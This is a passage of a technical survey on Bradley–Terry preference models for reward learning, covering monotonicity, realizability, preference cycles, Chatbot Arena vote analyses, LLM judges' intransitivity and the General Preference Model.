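This isn't obviously a mistake. If the first coordinate counts spelling errors, someone who prefers an item with one error to an item with two has given good evidence that errors are bad, so the score of an item with one error should fall relative to that of an item with none. Fageot and colleagues worry that a user who favors an item and then sees its score fall may stop trusting the system, withdraw honest comparisons or start reporting false ones to get the desired result. The worry seems strongest when the coordinates have no clear meaning, since the user may have preferred item a for a reason unrelated to the first coordinate.

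Fageot and colleagues call a learning method monotone if an item's estimated score never falls when the data change only in that item's favour. The data change in an item's favour when someone adds a comparison that the item wins by the largest possible margin, or when the margin in an existing comparison shifts towards the item.

Margins come in because the paper uses generalized Bradley–Terry models, in which people can report how strongly they prefer an item, for instance with a slider that runs from −1 to 1. If the score difference is t, the probability of a report m is proportional to

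f(m)·exp(m·t),

where f is the distribution of reports for two items with equal scores. If the only possible reports are −1/2 and 1/2, and they are equally likely at equal scores, the probability of the positive report is exp(t/2)/(exp(t/2) + exp(−t/2)) = σ(t), which is the ordinary Bradley–Terry model.

*Generalized Bradley-Terry Models for Score Estimation from Paired Comparisons* (2023) introduced these models with one free score per item, and that version is monotone. The 2025 paper replaces the free scores with linear ones, s_a = θ·φ_a, where φ_a is the embedding of item a in a fixed context. It chooses θ to minimize

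|θ|²/(2v) + ½ Σ w_ab·(s_a − s_b)² + Σ [Φ(s_a − s_b) − m·(s_a − s_b)].

The first term keeps the weights small, to a degree that depends on the prior variance v, and gives the scores a zero point. The second term pulls the scores of each pair of items together according to their similarity w_ab, which the developer sets in advance. The last term runs over the recorded comparisons. In it, Φ(t) is the logarithm of the average of exp(m·t) when m follows the distribution f. For win-or-lose data, this term is the usual −log σ loss plus a constant.

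### Embeddings that guarantee monotonicity

When a beats b, the comparison moves θ in the direction φ_a − φ_b, which changes a's score in proportion to φ_a·(φ_a − φ_b). The win therefore lowers a's score if φ_a·φ_b is greater than φ_a·φ_a. This happens in the example above, where φ_a·φ_b is 2 and φ_a·φ_a is 1. It cannot happen when the two embeddings have equal length.

With more than two items, the comparisons already in the data also matter. Fageot and colleagues give an example with embeddings a = (0,1), b = (1,1) and c = (1,0), in which people have already compared all three pairs. Every pair passes the two-item test, yet a further preference for a over b lowers a's score. The new preference directly lowers the first weight, which lowers c's score and leaves a's unchanged. But the earlier comparisons of a with c keep the gap between their scores close to its observed value, so a's score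 falls along with c's.

The linear model is guaranteed to be monotone for any report distribution f, any prior variance and any similarities if the embedding is what the paper calls a diffusion embedding. Let X be the matrix of inner products φ_a·φ_b between all the items, and let I be the identity matrix. An embedding is a diffusion embedding if, for every positive λ, the inverse of X + λI has no positive off-diagonal entries and all its row sums are positive.

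The proof uses a random walk. When X has an inverse, a preference for a over b changes a's score in proportion to M_aa − M_ab, where M is the inverse of X⁻¹/v + Y and the matrix Y contains the similarities and the earlier comparisons. Under the diffusion condition, M describes a walk that moves between items and eventually stops. M_aa and M_ab are proportional, with the same constant, to the probabilities that walks starting at a and b, respectively, end at a. To end at a, a walk from b must first reach a, and from then on it behaves like a walk that started there. M_ab therefore can't be larger than M_aa, so a's score can't fall.

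One-hot categories satisfy the condition. Suppose each YouTube video belongs to one channel, and a video's score is its channel's score plus s times a term specific to that video. Fageot and colleagues prove that this model is monotone for every value of s. The model also generalizes to new videos, which start with their channel's score. When s is 0, all the videos on a channel have the same score. As s grows, each video's score depends more on its own comparisons.

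The guarantee doesn't extend much further. Two sets of categories, such as channel and topic, can each be safe alone but unsafe together. A single numerical feature is safe only if it takes at most one positive value and one negative value besides zero, which rules out text length. Fageot and colleagues also drew random embeddings for 2 to 15 items in 1 to 15 dimensions. These were usually safe when there were many dimensions per item and rarely safe when the items far outnumbered the dimensions, as they do for a language model's responses.

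A general repair is to give each item its own free term and shrink the features. For any given set of comparisons and similarities, enough shrinking prevents violations. But the shrunken features also contribute less to the scores of new items, so this repair reduces the generalization that the features were meant to provide.

### What survives with nonlinear scores

A weaker property, pairwise monotonicity, holds for every linear embedding. Bareilles and colleagues prove that, with a suitable penalty on large weights, adding any number of wins for y over z never reduces the score gap between them. Both scores may fall, as long as z's falls at least as far. *The Benefits of Diversity* refines this for reports with margins, where the gap grows only if the reported margin is larger than the model predicted, so a mild preference for an item predicted to win easily narrows the gap.

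For neural networks, whose scores aren't linear in their parameters, Bareilles and colleagues prove only a local version. Suppose training has reached a minimum of the loss at which the loss curves upwards in every direction. If one then adds a comparison that y wins, with a very small weight ε, the gap between y and z changes by approximately

ε·(1 − σ(gap))·gᵀH⁻¹g,

where g is the gradient of the gap with respect to the parameters and H is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. Upward curvature in every direction makes this positive, unless g is zero. The result says nothing about large changes to the data or about training that stops early. Large networks may not meet the curvature condition either, because many different settings of their parameters can fit the data equally well.

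There is no comparable guarantee for individual scores. Bareilles and colleagues found a sufficient condition, which requires that in a matrix with a row for every possible response, no entry exceeds the diagonal entry of its row. They consider this highly unlikely to hold for a language model.

They also trained six Llama models, with one to eight billion parameters, on a public preference dataset using direct preference optimization. At each training step they recorded how the scores of the preferred and rejected responses changed. The scores of preferred responses sometimes fell, and those of rejected responses sometimes rose. The models without instruction training tended to behave better, but not consistently.

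The two-item test, with gradients in place of embeddings, suggests why this happens. Bareilles and colleagues show that a single small training step raises the preferred response's score if g_y·(g_y − g_z) is positive, where g_y and g_z are the gradients of the preferred and rejected responses' scores. Two responses to the same prompt often have a lot in common, so their gradients are likely to point in similar directions. When they do, the preferred response's score falls if the rejected response's gradient is sufficiently longer than the preferred one's.

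## Realizability and what is learned when it fails

For a linear Bradley–Terry model, realizability means that one weight vector θ gives the right preference probability for every pair of responses to every prompt. This combines four conditions: each response has a single score, the sigmoid is the right link function (the curve that turns score differences into probabilities), the score is a weighted sum of the given embedding's coordinates, and the same weights apply to every annotator. *Mind the Gap* (2026) distinguishes only two assumptions: that preferences follow a Bradley–Terry model for some reward function, and that the developer's model class contains that function.

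### What each condition rules out

Giving each response a single score rules out cycles. It also means that a response that outscores another must do better against every third response, as *Simple, Robust and Optimal Ranking from Pairwise Comparisons* (2015) notes, so a response can't do unusually well against one particular rival.

A wrong link function does less visible damage. If the noise is normal, as in Thurstone's model, each item still has a score, but no scores reproduce the preference probabilities exactly through the sigmoid. *Isotonic Bradley-Terry Model for Paired Comparison Data* (2026) proposes learning both the scores and an increasing link function from the data, by alternating between fitting one and fitting the other.

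Linearity fails when the embedding omits something that affects preferences. If the embedding in the warmth example left out distress, the correct weight on warmth would be 0.2 for calm users and 2.2 for distressed users, so no single weight would be right for both. Theoretical results usually also require bounded weights or scores, which rules out near-certain preferences. For example, if every score lies between −1 and 1, no response can beat another more than about 88% of the time.

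The last condition fails when annotators want different things. Suppose A, B and C have 2, 1 and 0 units of some feature, and half the annotators give it a weight of 3 while the other half give it a weight of −1. Each half fits the Bradley–Terry model exactly. But in the pooled data, A beats B 61% of the time, B beats C 61% of the time, and A beats C only 56% of the time. No single set of scores gives those three numbers, so disagreement about weights can look like the absence of a score. Pooling can even produce a preference cycle when no individual annotator has one, as *Learning Parametric Distributions from Samples and Preferences* (2025) points out. Pairwise data may not reveal the cause. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) cites a result that pairwise data cannot identify the hidden mix of annotator types, and that identifying it requires rankings of three or more responses.

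### Identifiability and coverage are different problems

Realizability means that correct weights exist. Identifiability means that the preference probabilities on the compared pairs determine the weights. Coverage is how well those pairs span the directions of the embedding space that matter later.

A model can be realizable without being identifiable, as when annotators compare only items that differ in their first coordinate and no other. If one comparison in ten thousand involves the second coordinate, the data determine its weight, but coverage is poor and the estimate will stay noisy until many more comparisons are collected. If annotators' preferences form a cycle and they have compared every pair thousands of times, coverage is excellent and the best-fitting scores are unique, but they are still wrong because no scores can represent a cycle. Collecting more comparisons, or comparisons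 between different items, can solve the first two problems but not the third.

### The loop test

There is an exact test for whether scores exist. Take a chain of comparisons that returns to its starting item, and add up the log-odds of each item over the next. If the Bradley–Terry model holds, the sum around a loop of three items is

(r_A − r_B) + (r_B − r_C) + (r_C − r_A) = 0,

and longer loops cancel in the same way.

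Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, proves the converse when comparisons connect all the items and no preference is unanimous. If the log-odds sum to zero around every loop, scores exist and are unique up to a shift. One item can be given a score of zero, and every other item's score is then the total log-odds along any path of comparisons from it to that first item. The choice of path doesn't matter, because two paths with different totals would form a loop with a nonzero sum. *A Mathematical Theory of Ranking* (2026) proves the same theorem for data in which every pair is compared, and adds that with linear scores, each feature's contribution separately sums to zero around every loop.

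Preferences can fail the test without forming a cycle, as in the Paris example, where the log-odds around the loop sum to 4.6. Because the test uses log-odds, it also checks whether the sigmoid correctly converts score differences into win rates. If the noise is normal, as in Thurstone's model, and A beats B and B beats C 73% of the time each, the log-odds around the loop sum to about −0.10 instead of zero. These preferences fail the test slightly, even though Thurstone's model can assign them scores.

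If annotators have compared every pair, checking triangles is enough to establish consistency. *Statistical ranking and combinatorial Hodge theory* (2008) explains that longer loops can be inconsistent when some pairs are missing. For example, if four items form a ring in which each beats the next 60% of the time, and nobody has compared opposite items, there are no triangles to check. Yet the log-odds around the ring sum to 1.62, whereas consistent scores would give zero.

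When the comparisons in a dataset form no loops, for example when each prompt has only two responses, a model with a free score for every response can match any preference probabilities strictly between 0 and 1. Such a match is no evidence that the scores would correctly predict a comparison with a third response.

### A cycle with no right answer

The simplest failure is a cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each two times in three. Each comparison has log-odds of log 2, so the sum around the cycle is 3 log 2, or about 2.08, instead of the zero that a Bradley–Terry model requires.

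Suppose annotators compare the three pairs equally often. At the maximum-likelihood scores, each item's predicted number of wins equals its actual number. Every item here wins two-thirds of its comparisons with one rival and one-third with the other, so each wins half overall. Equal scores predict this, and because the loss is convex, they minimize it, uniquely up to adding a constant to every score. The fitted model therefore predicts 1/2 for every pair, just as it would if annotators were choosing at random.

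A prediction of 1/2 has a loss of log 2, or 0.693 nats, per comparison (a nat is the unit of loss when the logarithm is natural). Predicting the true 2/3 would have an average loss of

−(2/3)·log(2/3) − (1/3)·log(1/3) = 0.637 nats.

The difference, about 0.057 nats per comparison, is unavoidable for any model that gives each item one score. Xing's general approximation splits the log-odds into a part that scores can reproduce and a cyclic remainder, and estimates the difference as roughly one-eighth of the remainder's average square. The approximation is most accurate when the log-odds are small. Here each log-odds, 0.693, is entirely cyclic, so the estimate is 0.060.

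### When winners and losers come from independent draws

Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, start from the dataset instead of from a theory of choice. Let P(x,y,y') be the probability that a record has prompt x, winner y and loser y'. They prove that a Bradley–Terry model can represent the preferences in the data if and only if there is a positive function h such that

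P(x,y,y') / P(x,y',y) = h(x,y) / h(x,y')

for every pair that occurs. The left side is the odds that y beats y', so h is Zermelo's strength made dependent on the context, and the score is log h. If one multiplies these ratios around a loop, the strengths cancel and the product is 1, which is the loop test before taking logarithms.

Their next theorem gives a way of producing data that always meet this condition. Suppose that, given the prompt, someone draws the winner from a distribution p+ and independently draws the loser from a distribution p−. The ratio is then

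p+(y|x)·p−(y'|x) / (p+(y'|x)·p−(y|x)),

which has the required form, with the score

r(x,y) = log(p+(y|x)/p−(y|x)).

For example, suppose three responses have probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 of appearing as the winner and 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5 of appearing as the loser. Their strengths are then 3, 1 and 0.2. The first response beats the second in 0.6 × 0.3 = 18% of records and loses to it in 0.3 × 0.2 = 6%, so the odds are 3 to 1. The odds of the second over the third are 5 to 1, and those of the first over the third are 15 to 1, consistent with the model.

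A developer can arrange this by taking preferred responses from a strong language model and rejected ones from a weak model. The resulting scores measure how much more likely the strong model is than the weak one to write a response, which may not match the response's quality. A harmless verbal habit of the strong model would earn a response a high score too.

Conversely, if a Bradley–Terry model can represent the preferences, the theorem guarantees only that some dataset with independent winners and losers has the same preference probabilities. The winners and losers in the actual dataset may be dependent. For example, if a developer only pairs responses of similar length, long winners will tend to appear with long losers, yet annotators' choices may still follow the model perfectly. Pukdee and colleagues suggest treating strong dependence as a warning sign, for instance when someone has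 produced the preferred response by editing the rejected one. That seems reasonable as long as one doesn't treat dependence as proof of misspecification. They acknowledge that testing for independence may be difficult in high-dimensional data.

### Fitting as a projection

Pukdee and colleagues also describe what maximum likelihood learns whether or not the model is right. Consider one pair for which the true preference probability is p and the model predicts q. The expected loss is

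−p·log q − (1−p)·log(1−q) = H(p) + KL(p‖q).

H(p) is the entropy of the choice, the loss that remains even with perfect predictions. KL(p‖q) = p·log(p/q) + (1−p)·log((1−p)/(1−q)) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero only when q equals p. In the cycle above, these two terms are 0.637 and 0.057.

Averaged over the dataset, the loss is therefore a constant plus the average divergence, with each pair weighted by how often annotators compare it. Minimizing the loss projects the true preferences onto the nearest Bradley–Terry model, as measured by this weighted average. If the model is realizable, one θ makes every divergence zero, so the weighting doesn't affect which probabilities a developer learns with unlimited data. Otherwise, reducing the error on some pairs increases it on others, and the weighting determines how the model trades off these errors. *Why DPO is a Misspecified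 Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) proves a similar result for direct preference optimization, where the class of policies limits which rewards the method can represent.

Pukdee and colleagues tested this in a simulation with 16 items that served as both contexts and responses. One version of the data followed a Bradley–Terry model. To make the other, they added small cycles that didn't change each item's total number of wins, and therefore didn't change the best-fitting scores. They trained small neural networks on between 128 and 131,072 comparisons, with five repetitions.

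| Data | Error in scores, fewest comparisons | Error in scores, most comparisons | Error in probabilities, fewest comparisons | Error in probabilities, most comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry | 0.24 | 0.10 | 6.9 points | 2.8 points |
| With added cycles | 0.25 | 0.07 | 10.2 points | 6.6 points |

The networks learned the scores about equally well with and without cycles in the data, but their probabilities remained much less accurate with cycles. Scores that converge as data accumulate are therefore not evidence that the model fits.

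### How the choice of pairs changes the scores

The cycle shows how much the weighting can matter. The table below gives the maximum-likelihood scores with unlimited data, shifted to average zero. For comparison, the last column uses the three items from the earlier linear example, where preferences do follow the model.

| Share of comparisons: A–B, B–C, C–A | Scores of A, B, C in the cycle | Scores of A, B, C when the model is realizable |
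|---|---|---|
| 33%, 33%, 33% | 0, 0, 0 | 0.83, 0.33, −1.17 |
| 45%, 45%, 10% | 0.37, 0, −0.37 | 0.83, 0.33, −1.17 |
| 10%, 45%, 45% | −0.37, 0.37, 0 | 0.83, 0.33, −1.17 |
| 45%, 10%, 45% | 0, −0.37, 0.37 | 0.83, 0.33, −1.17 |

When A usually beats B, B usually beats C, and C usually beats A, the model can rank any of the three first, depending on how often annotators compare each pair, even if their preferences stay the same. If they rarely compare C with A, the model mostly fits A's wins over B and B's wins over C. It then predicts that A beats C 68% of the time, though A wins only 33% of those comparisons.

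*Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) proves that if no Bradley–Terry model captures the preferences, the best-fitting reward depends on the distribution that generates the responses. This is a problem in language-model training because training changes the policy, and a reward model fitted to the new policy's responses would give different scores even with the same annotators.

Adding near-copies of an item has a similar effect. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) describes how adding clones of a competitor can distort Elo ratings, which are Bradley–Terry scores updated after every game. If the cycle contains ten copies of B instead of one and annotators compare all pairs equally often, A wins 64% of its comparisons and C wins 36%, so A ranks first.

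That calculation uses a theorem from *Is Elo Rating Reliable?* (Tang, Wang and Jin, 2025). If the developer draws the two competitors in each comparison independently from the same distribution, the fitted scores rank competitors by average win rate. This ranking is correct under strong stochastic transitivity, but not necessarily under weaker conditions.

Xing gives an example with no cycle, in which A is the best of three answers and B the second best. A's advantages are hard to notice, so annotators prefer it to each of the others only 60% of the time. B's advantage over C is obvious, and they prefer B 88% of the time. The majority is correct for every pair, but when all pairs are sampled equally, the fitted scores are 0.98 for A, 1.11 for B and 0 for C. B ranks first because it wins 64% of its comparisons, while A wins 60%.

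Even under strong stochastic transitivity, the fitted scores can rank players wrongly if the pairing is uneven. Tang and colleagues construct an example with five players, numbered from strongest to weakest, who satisfy this condition. Only four pairs ever play: 1 and 2, 2 and 4, 3 and 5, and 4 and 5. These pairings form no loops, so the model fits all four win rates perfectly. With unlimited data, player 2 gets a score of 0.89 and player 3 a score of 4.60. The model therefore predicts that player 3 beats player 2 about 98% of the time, but player 2 would actually win 60% of their games. Players 2 and 3 would each beat player 5 in 99% of games, but only player 3 ever plays against player 5.

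If the Bradley–Terry model were true, these four pairs would be enough to rank everyone. In a simulation with 10,000 games, the confidence intervals for players 2 and 3 were 0.72 to 1.17 and 4.18 to 4.68. Such intervals account for sampling noise but not for the model being wrong.

A Bradley–Terry model can be wrong even when preferences are transitive. *Stochastically Transitive Models for Pairwise Comparisons* (Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2015) gives examples of transitive preferences that Bradley–Terry and Thurstone models fit poorly. *On the Limitations of the Elo, Real-World Games are Transitive, not Additive* (Bertrand, Czarnecki and Gidel, 2022) proves that Elo fails to extract the ranking structure of some simple transitive games.

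One response is to choose the weighting deliberately. *Nonparametric LLM Evaluation from Preference Data* (2026) defines the target as the least-squares fit of score differences to the log-odds, with every pair weighted equally, so the target doesn't depend on how often each pair appears in the data. Estimating it requires a preference probability for every pair. The model is still misspecified, and the items in the cycle still all get a score of zero.

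A model whose assumptions are false can still predict better than a more flexible one when data are scarce. Tang and colleagues simulated 100,000 games with transitive preferences that didn't follow a Bradley–Terry model. With 1,000 players, Elo predicted results well, while a more flexible system that gives each player several numbers had too few games per player to learn from. The flexible system could do better when there were only 100 players.

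### What a larger network can fix

A common defence is that these problems come from using a linear score with a poor embedding. Developers typically train a reward model's embedding network together with θ. The score is still linear in the network's last layer, but a large enough network can represent almost any function of the prompt and response. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) supports this defence by proving that, given enough comparisons in the embedding space, the estimated reward converges to the true one up to an additive constant.

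This is a good answer to the worry about linearity if the developer trains the embedding along with θ, although a richer embedding is harder to learn. But the proof assumes that a true reward exists and that choices follow the sigmoid. A network of any size assigns one number to each of A, B and C, and the differences between these numbers sum to zero around a loop, so the excess loss in the two-thirds cycle stays at 0.057 nats. A larger network also doesn't change the link function, and it can't give different annotators different scores unless the developer includes information about the annotator in the context.

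When each prompt has only two responses, the defence may look stronger than it is, because the comparisons form no loops and a flexible network can match all the preference probabilities in the data. The additive assumption becomes important when the policy writes a third response, and the model can then make the same mistake as with players 2 and 3.

Realizability also doesn't guarantee that the scores measure what a developer wants. In Xing's model, the log-odds of a choice are η + β·Δ, where Δ is the difference in value that an annotator would see after careful thought, β is how attentive the annotator is, and η is a bias, such as a liking for familiar formats. Comparisons reveal only this sum, so a 50% split can mean that two answers are equally good or that nobody noticed the difference. Neither a larger network nor more of the same data can distinguish these cases.

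Some biases pass the loop test. Suppose β is always 1 and annotators add 1 to the score of any answer with bullet points. A bulleted answer that is worse than a plain one by 0.5 then wins 62% of the time. The log-odds still sum to zero around every loop, so the Bradley–Terry model describes the annotators' choice probabilities exactly, but it gives the worse answer the higher score.

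## Whether real comparisons fit the model

The loop test uses exact preference probabilities, but real datasets contain only a few judgments per pair, often just one, so chance alone produces cycles. Suppose the Bradley–Terry model is exactly right, and A, B and C have scores of 2, 1 and 0. If someone judges each pair once, the three answers form a cycle 13% of the time. If the three items have equal scores, this rises to 25%, because two of the eight equally likely sets of answers are cycles. A raw count of cycles is therefore weak evidence against the model.

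The direction of the cycles is more informative. When the log-odds around a loop sum to zero, independent judgments are equally likely to produce the cycle "A over B, B over C, C over A" and its reverse. In the example, each has a probability of 6.4%. If instead A has a two-in-three chance of beating B, B of beating C, and C of beating A, the forward cycle appears in 30% of trials and the reverse in 4%.

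Disagreement among annotators is weak evidence against the model too. If people prefer one response 80% of the time, two independent judgments match 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²). People repeated their own choices at the same rate in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*. The Bradley–Terry model is compatible with any agreement rate of 50% or more, so low agreement may only mean that the score differences are small.

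*Minimax Hypothesis Testing for the Bradley-Terry-Luce Model* (2024) develops a test of whether a dataset fits the model. With enough data, a good test will reject any model that is even slightly wrong, so the size of the misfit matters more than whether a test can detect it.

### Votes between chatbots

Chatbot Arena is a public website where people compare anonymous answers from two language models and vote for one. Its leaderboard gives each model a single Bradley–Terry score. Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.8 million of these votes in *Similar Models, Broken Odds*. The votes were cast between April 2023 and August 2024 and covered 129 models. They looked for the pattern seen in the Paris example, where shared noise makes choices between near-copies more lopsided than their scores imply.

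The preference model multiplies the score difference by a factor k that depends on how the two models being compared are related. This factor is 1 for unrelated models, but the Bradley–Terry model requires it to be 1 for every pair. A repeat of the analysis used about 136,000 votes from 2025, which covered 53 newer models.

| Relation between the two models | k, 2023–24 votes | 95% interval | k, 2025 votes |
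|---|---|---|---|
| Versions of the same model | 1.37 | 1.20 to 1.76 | 1.24 |
| Different sizes, same generation | 1.26 | 1.14 to 1.34 | 1.15 |
| Same lab, different generation | 1.12 | 1.01 to 1.19 | 1.17 |

With a k of 1.37, a model whose score predicts a 70% win rate wins 76% of the time. For example, Llama 3 70B won 64.7% of its 7,797 non-tied votes against the smaller Llama 3 8B, while the two models' results against shared opponents predict only 60.3%.

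Bakshi and colleagues also checked additivity without fitting k. For each pair of models, they compared the log-odds from direct votes with the log-odds implied by results against shared opponents. If log-odds add up, the slope relating the two should be 1. It was 0.99 for unrelated models, and 1.28, 1.23 and 1.10 for the three kinds of related models. The result for unrelated models is good evidence that log-odds add up on average, though individual pairs could still deviate in either direction.

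The evidence also supports the shared-noise explanation fairly well. In the 2025 votes, the similarity in wording between two models' answers predicted how lopsided the votes were, and knowing the models' family added little to the prediction. The size of the effect is less certain, because related models tie more often than unrelated ones, and counting a tie as half a win for each model reduces the largest factor from 1.37 to 1.19.

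The misfit has a modest practical effect. On votes held back from fitting, the ordinary scores put the odds between related models about 9% too close to even. A correction with four to six extra parameters roughly halved this error but barely changed the order of the leaderboard. The misfit therefore matters more to a lab estimating how often its new version beats the old one than to someone reading the ranking. Bakshi and colleagues suggest that reward models may have the same problem, but only as a hypothesis, because the Arena scores a model across many prompts while a reward model scores one response to one prompt.

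Xing applied the loop test to Arena votes and found a cyclic component larger than sampling noise would produce. The resulting loss was within about ten percent of the earlier approximation's prediction. Xing attributes such cycles to limited attention. But limited attention would make votes between hard-to-distinguish models less lopsided, and Bakshi and colleagues found that votes between near-copies were more lopsided.

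### Language models as judges

A language model can judge every pair in a large set of responses, so its cycles are easier to measure than people's. *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Xu, Ruis and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-3.5-Turbo to compare answers to the instructions in AlpacaEval, a standard test set. It presented each pair in both orders and averaged the results.

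When judging answers from four selected trios of models, GPT-4-Turbo had intransitive preferences on 4.0% to 8.5% of instructions, and GPT-3.5-Turbo on 20.9% to 22.9%, which is close to the 25% expected from coin flips. Swapping the order of the answers reversed at least one of GPT-3.5-Turbo's three preferences on more than 96% of instructions, so it was mostly responding to position. GPT-4-Turbo's rate was highest when the three models were about equally good. But some of its intransitive preferences occurred on instructions where order made no difference, so position bias cannot be the only cause.

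Adding a checklist to the judge's prompt reduced the cycles slightly. Asking the judge to reason step by step reduced position bias but produced more cycles.

Both judges are now old. *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026), a study of long answers to questions, found violation rates of 4.7% for GPT-4o, 12.2% for Llama-4 and 15.3% for Gemini-2.5, so a later model isn't necessarily a more consistent judge. These rates aren't directly comparable with the earlier ones, because the study counts only trios where the first two choices leave a cycle possible. A judge choosing at random would complete a cycle in half of those trios.

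Cycles on individual instructions can disappear in the average. When Xu and colleagues averaged GPT-4-Turbo's judgments over all instructions, they found no cycles among 20 models. The averages still didn't fit the Bradley–Terry model exactly. GPT-4-Turbo's answers beat GPT-4o's 50% of the time, and GPT-4o's beat Claude 3 Opus's 68% of the time. Under that model, GPT-4-Turbo's answers should also have beaten Claude 3 Opus's 68% of the time, but they won 72%.

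Despite this, Bradley–Terry scores were a useful summary. Xu and colleagues fitted them to comparisons between every pair of models, and the resulting ranking had a 96.4% correlation with the Arena's ranking from human votes, after adjusting for answer length. AlpacaEval's usual method, which compares every model with the same opponent, reached 95.0%.

### Summed reward or regret

Preferences can also fit a Bradley–Terry model whose scores measure something other than what the developer assumes. When people compare short clips of a robot or game character, developers usually assume that a clip's score is the sum of the rewards earned in it. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox et al., 2022) proposes instead that people compare regret, which is how much worse the behaviour is than the best possible behaviour from the same starting point.

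Suppose a robot loses one point for every step until it reaches its goal. Two clips each show it taking two steps, so both have a summed reward of −2. In the first clip it walks towards the goal, which is the best it can do, so its regret is 0. In the second it walks away, wasting two steps and adding two more to get back, so its regret is 4. A model based on summed reward predicts that people will choose each clip half the time, while one based on regret predicts that they will choose the first σ(4) = 98% of the time. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) uses a similar example and predicts that most readers will prefer the clip with lower regret.

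Knox and colleagues found that regret described human preferences better than summed reward did. They also found that the change in the situation's value from the start to the end of a clip gives information about preferences that summed reward does not.

Both models give each clip a single score and apply the sigmoid to the difference, so the loop test could not have detected this mistake in how the score depends on the rewards. The mistake disappears when people compare complete responses to the same prompt and each response has a single reward. A response's regret is then the best achievable reward for that prompt minus its own reward, and the best achievable reward cancels in a comparison. The choice between the models matters mainly for clips that stop before the task is finished or start from different situations.

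A developer can also try to make people fit the model. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) describes experiments that randomly assigned subjects to a control group or to groups encouraged to compare either regret or summed reward. One experiment trained people in one setting and then collected their preferences in another. Another replaced the question "Which path do you prefer?" with one worded to encourage the assumed model. This approach is practical for paid annotators but not for people who vote on a public website.

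### The General Preference Model

If human preferences contain cycles, a model needs more than one number per response to represent them. One option is a network that takes both responses as input and outputs a preference probability. Comparing every pair among ten responses then takes 45 runs of the network, instead of the ten needed to score each response separately, and the network's output for a pair can change when their order is reversed.

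Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models*, avoid both problems with their General Preference Model, presented at the ICML conference in 2025. The network reads each response once, together with the prompt, and gives it a vector. In the simplest version, y has the vector (a, b), y' has the vector (a', b'), and

log-odds(y over y') = a·b' − b·a'.

Swapping the responses reverses the sign, as it should. If b is 1 for every response, the formula becomes a − a', which is the Bradley–Terry model with a as the score. If the vectors instead have length 1 and point at angles t and t', the formula becomes sin(t' − t). Each response then beats those less than half a turn anticlockwise from it. Three responses spaced evenly around a circle therefore form a cycle:

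| Response | Angle | Vector | Beats | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0° | (1, 0) | B | 0.87 |
| B | 120° | (−0.5, 0.87) | C | 0.87 |
| C | 240° | (−0.5, −0.87) | A | 0.87 |

Each response beats the next one in the cycle 70% of the time, which corresponds to log-odds of 0.85. The full model multiplies the log-odds by a factor computed from the prompt. A factor of about 0.82 reduces them to 0.69, which gives the two-thirds win rate of the earlier cycle.

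Longer vectors give a sum of several such terms. Zhang and colleagues prove that vectors of length 2k can reproduce any log-odds among k responses. Comparing ten responses still takes only ten runs of the network, plus a little arithmetic for each pair.

Fixing the dimension of the vectors limits which preferences they can represent. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves that two-dimensional vectors cannot represent a cycle of three responses and a fourth response that beats them all. The vectors in a cycle must surround the origin, but a response can only beat those on one side of the line through the origin and its own vector. The paper's hybrid model adds an ordinary score difference to the cyclic term, so a response can beat a whole cycle if its score is high enough.

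### Results on cyclic and ordinary data

Zhang and colleagues tested the model on cycles using UltraFeedback, a dataset with separate ratings of each response for honesty, truthfulness, helpfulness and instruction following. They picked sets of three responses and changed the criterion from one comparison to the next, so that A might beat B on honesty while B beats C on helpfulness. On four such datasets, with 216 to 363 examples each, the General Preference Model predicted 100% of preferences correctly, while a Bradley–Terry reward model predicted 50.0% to 62.9% correctly.

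Comparing the Bradley–Terry result to random guessing is a little unfair. Any ranking of three items in a cycle gets at least one of the three preferences wrong, so the highest possible accuracy is 67% if the test includes all three equally often. Three of the four results were above 61%. More importantly, the researchers created these cycles, so the experiment shows that the model can learn cycles, but not that people's preferences contain them.

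An appendix to the paper gives examples meant to show preference cycles in which the criterion stays the same. In one, response A beats B because it is more accurate, and B beats C because it discusses the right institution, so the criterion does seem to change. Adding up the four ratings gives C 17 points, A 14 and B 13, which is a consistent order.

The evidence from ordinary preference data is mixed. Both papers trained reward models on about 80,000 comparisons and tested them on benchmarks in which the model must pick the better response. The table shows each paper's best result across the vector lengths it tried.

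| Language model and benchmark | Bradley–Terry | General Preference Model | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B, RewardBench | 74.9% | 82.3% | not in this comparison |
| Llama 3.1 8B, RewardBench | 90.6% | 91.9% | not in this comparison |
| Gemma 2B, RewardBench 2 | 55.9% | 56.4% | 57.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, RewardBench 2 | 70.1% | 70.1% | 71.0% |

The 7.4-point gain for the small model is large, but it falls to 1.3 points for the larger model and nearly vanishes on RewardBench 2. RewardBench consists of separate pairs of better and worse responses, so the gain there presumably comes from something other than representing cycles, such as the extra parameters. The hybrid's advantage with Llama is also fragile. When Huang and colleagues removed a constraint from a larger version, its accuracy rose from 70.7% to 71.3%, a change nearly as large as the advantage.

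Zhang and colleagues also used each kind of model to train a language model. After three rounds, the policies trained with the General Preference Model had higher win rates in all four settings, but they wrote longer answers. After a correction for length, their win rates were lower in all four.

### Noise, averaging or real cycles

A common reply is that most cycles are mistakes. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) describes a data pipeline that corrects or down-weights comparisons when they create cycles that contradict a reward model aligned with human judgments. It reports that intransitivity is more common in subjective areas. Near ties could explain this, but so could people using several criteria. Cleaning the comparisons this way may improve the training data, but a good fit to the cleaned data is then no evidence that scores could represent the original preferences.

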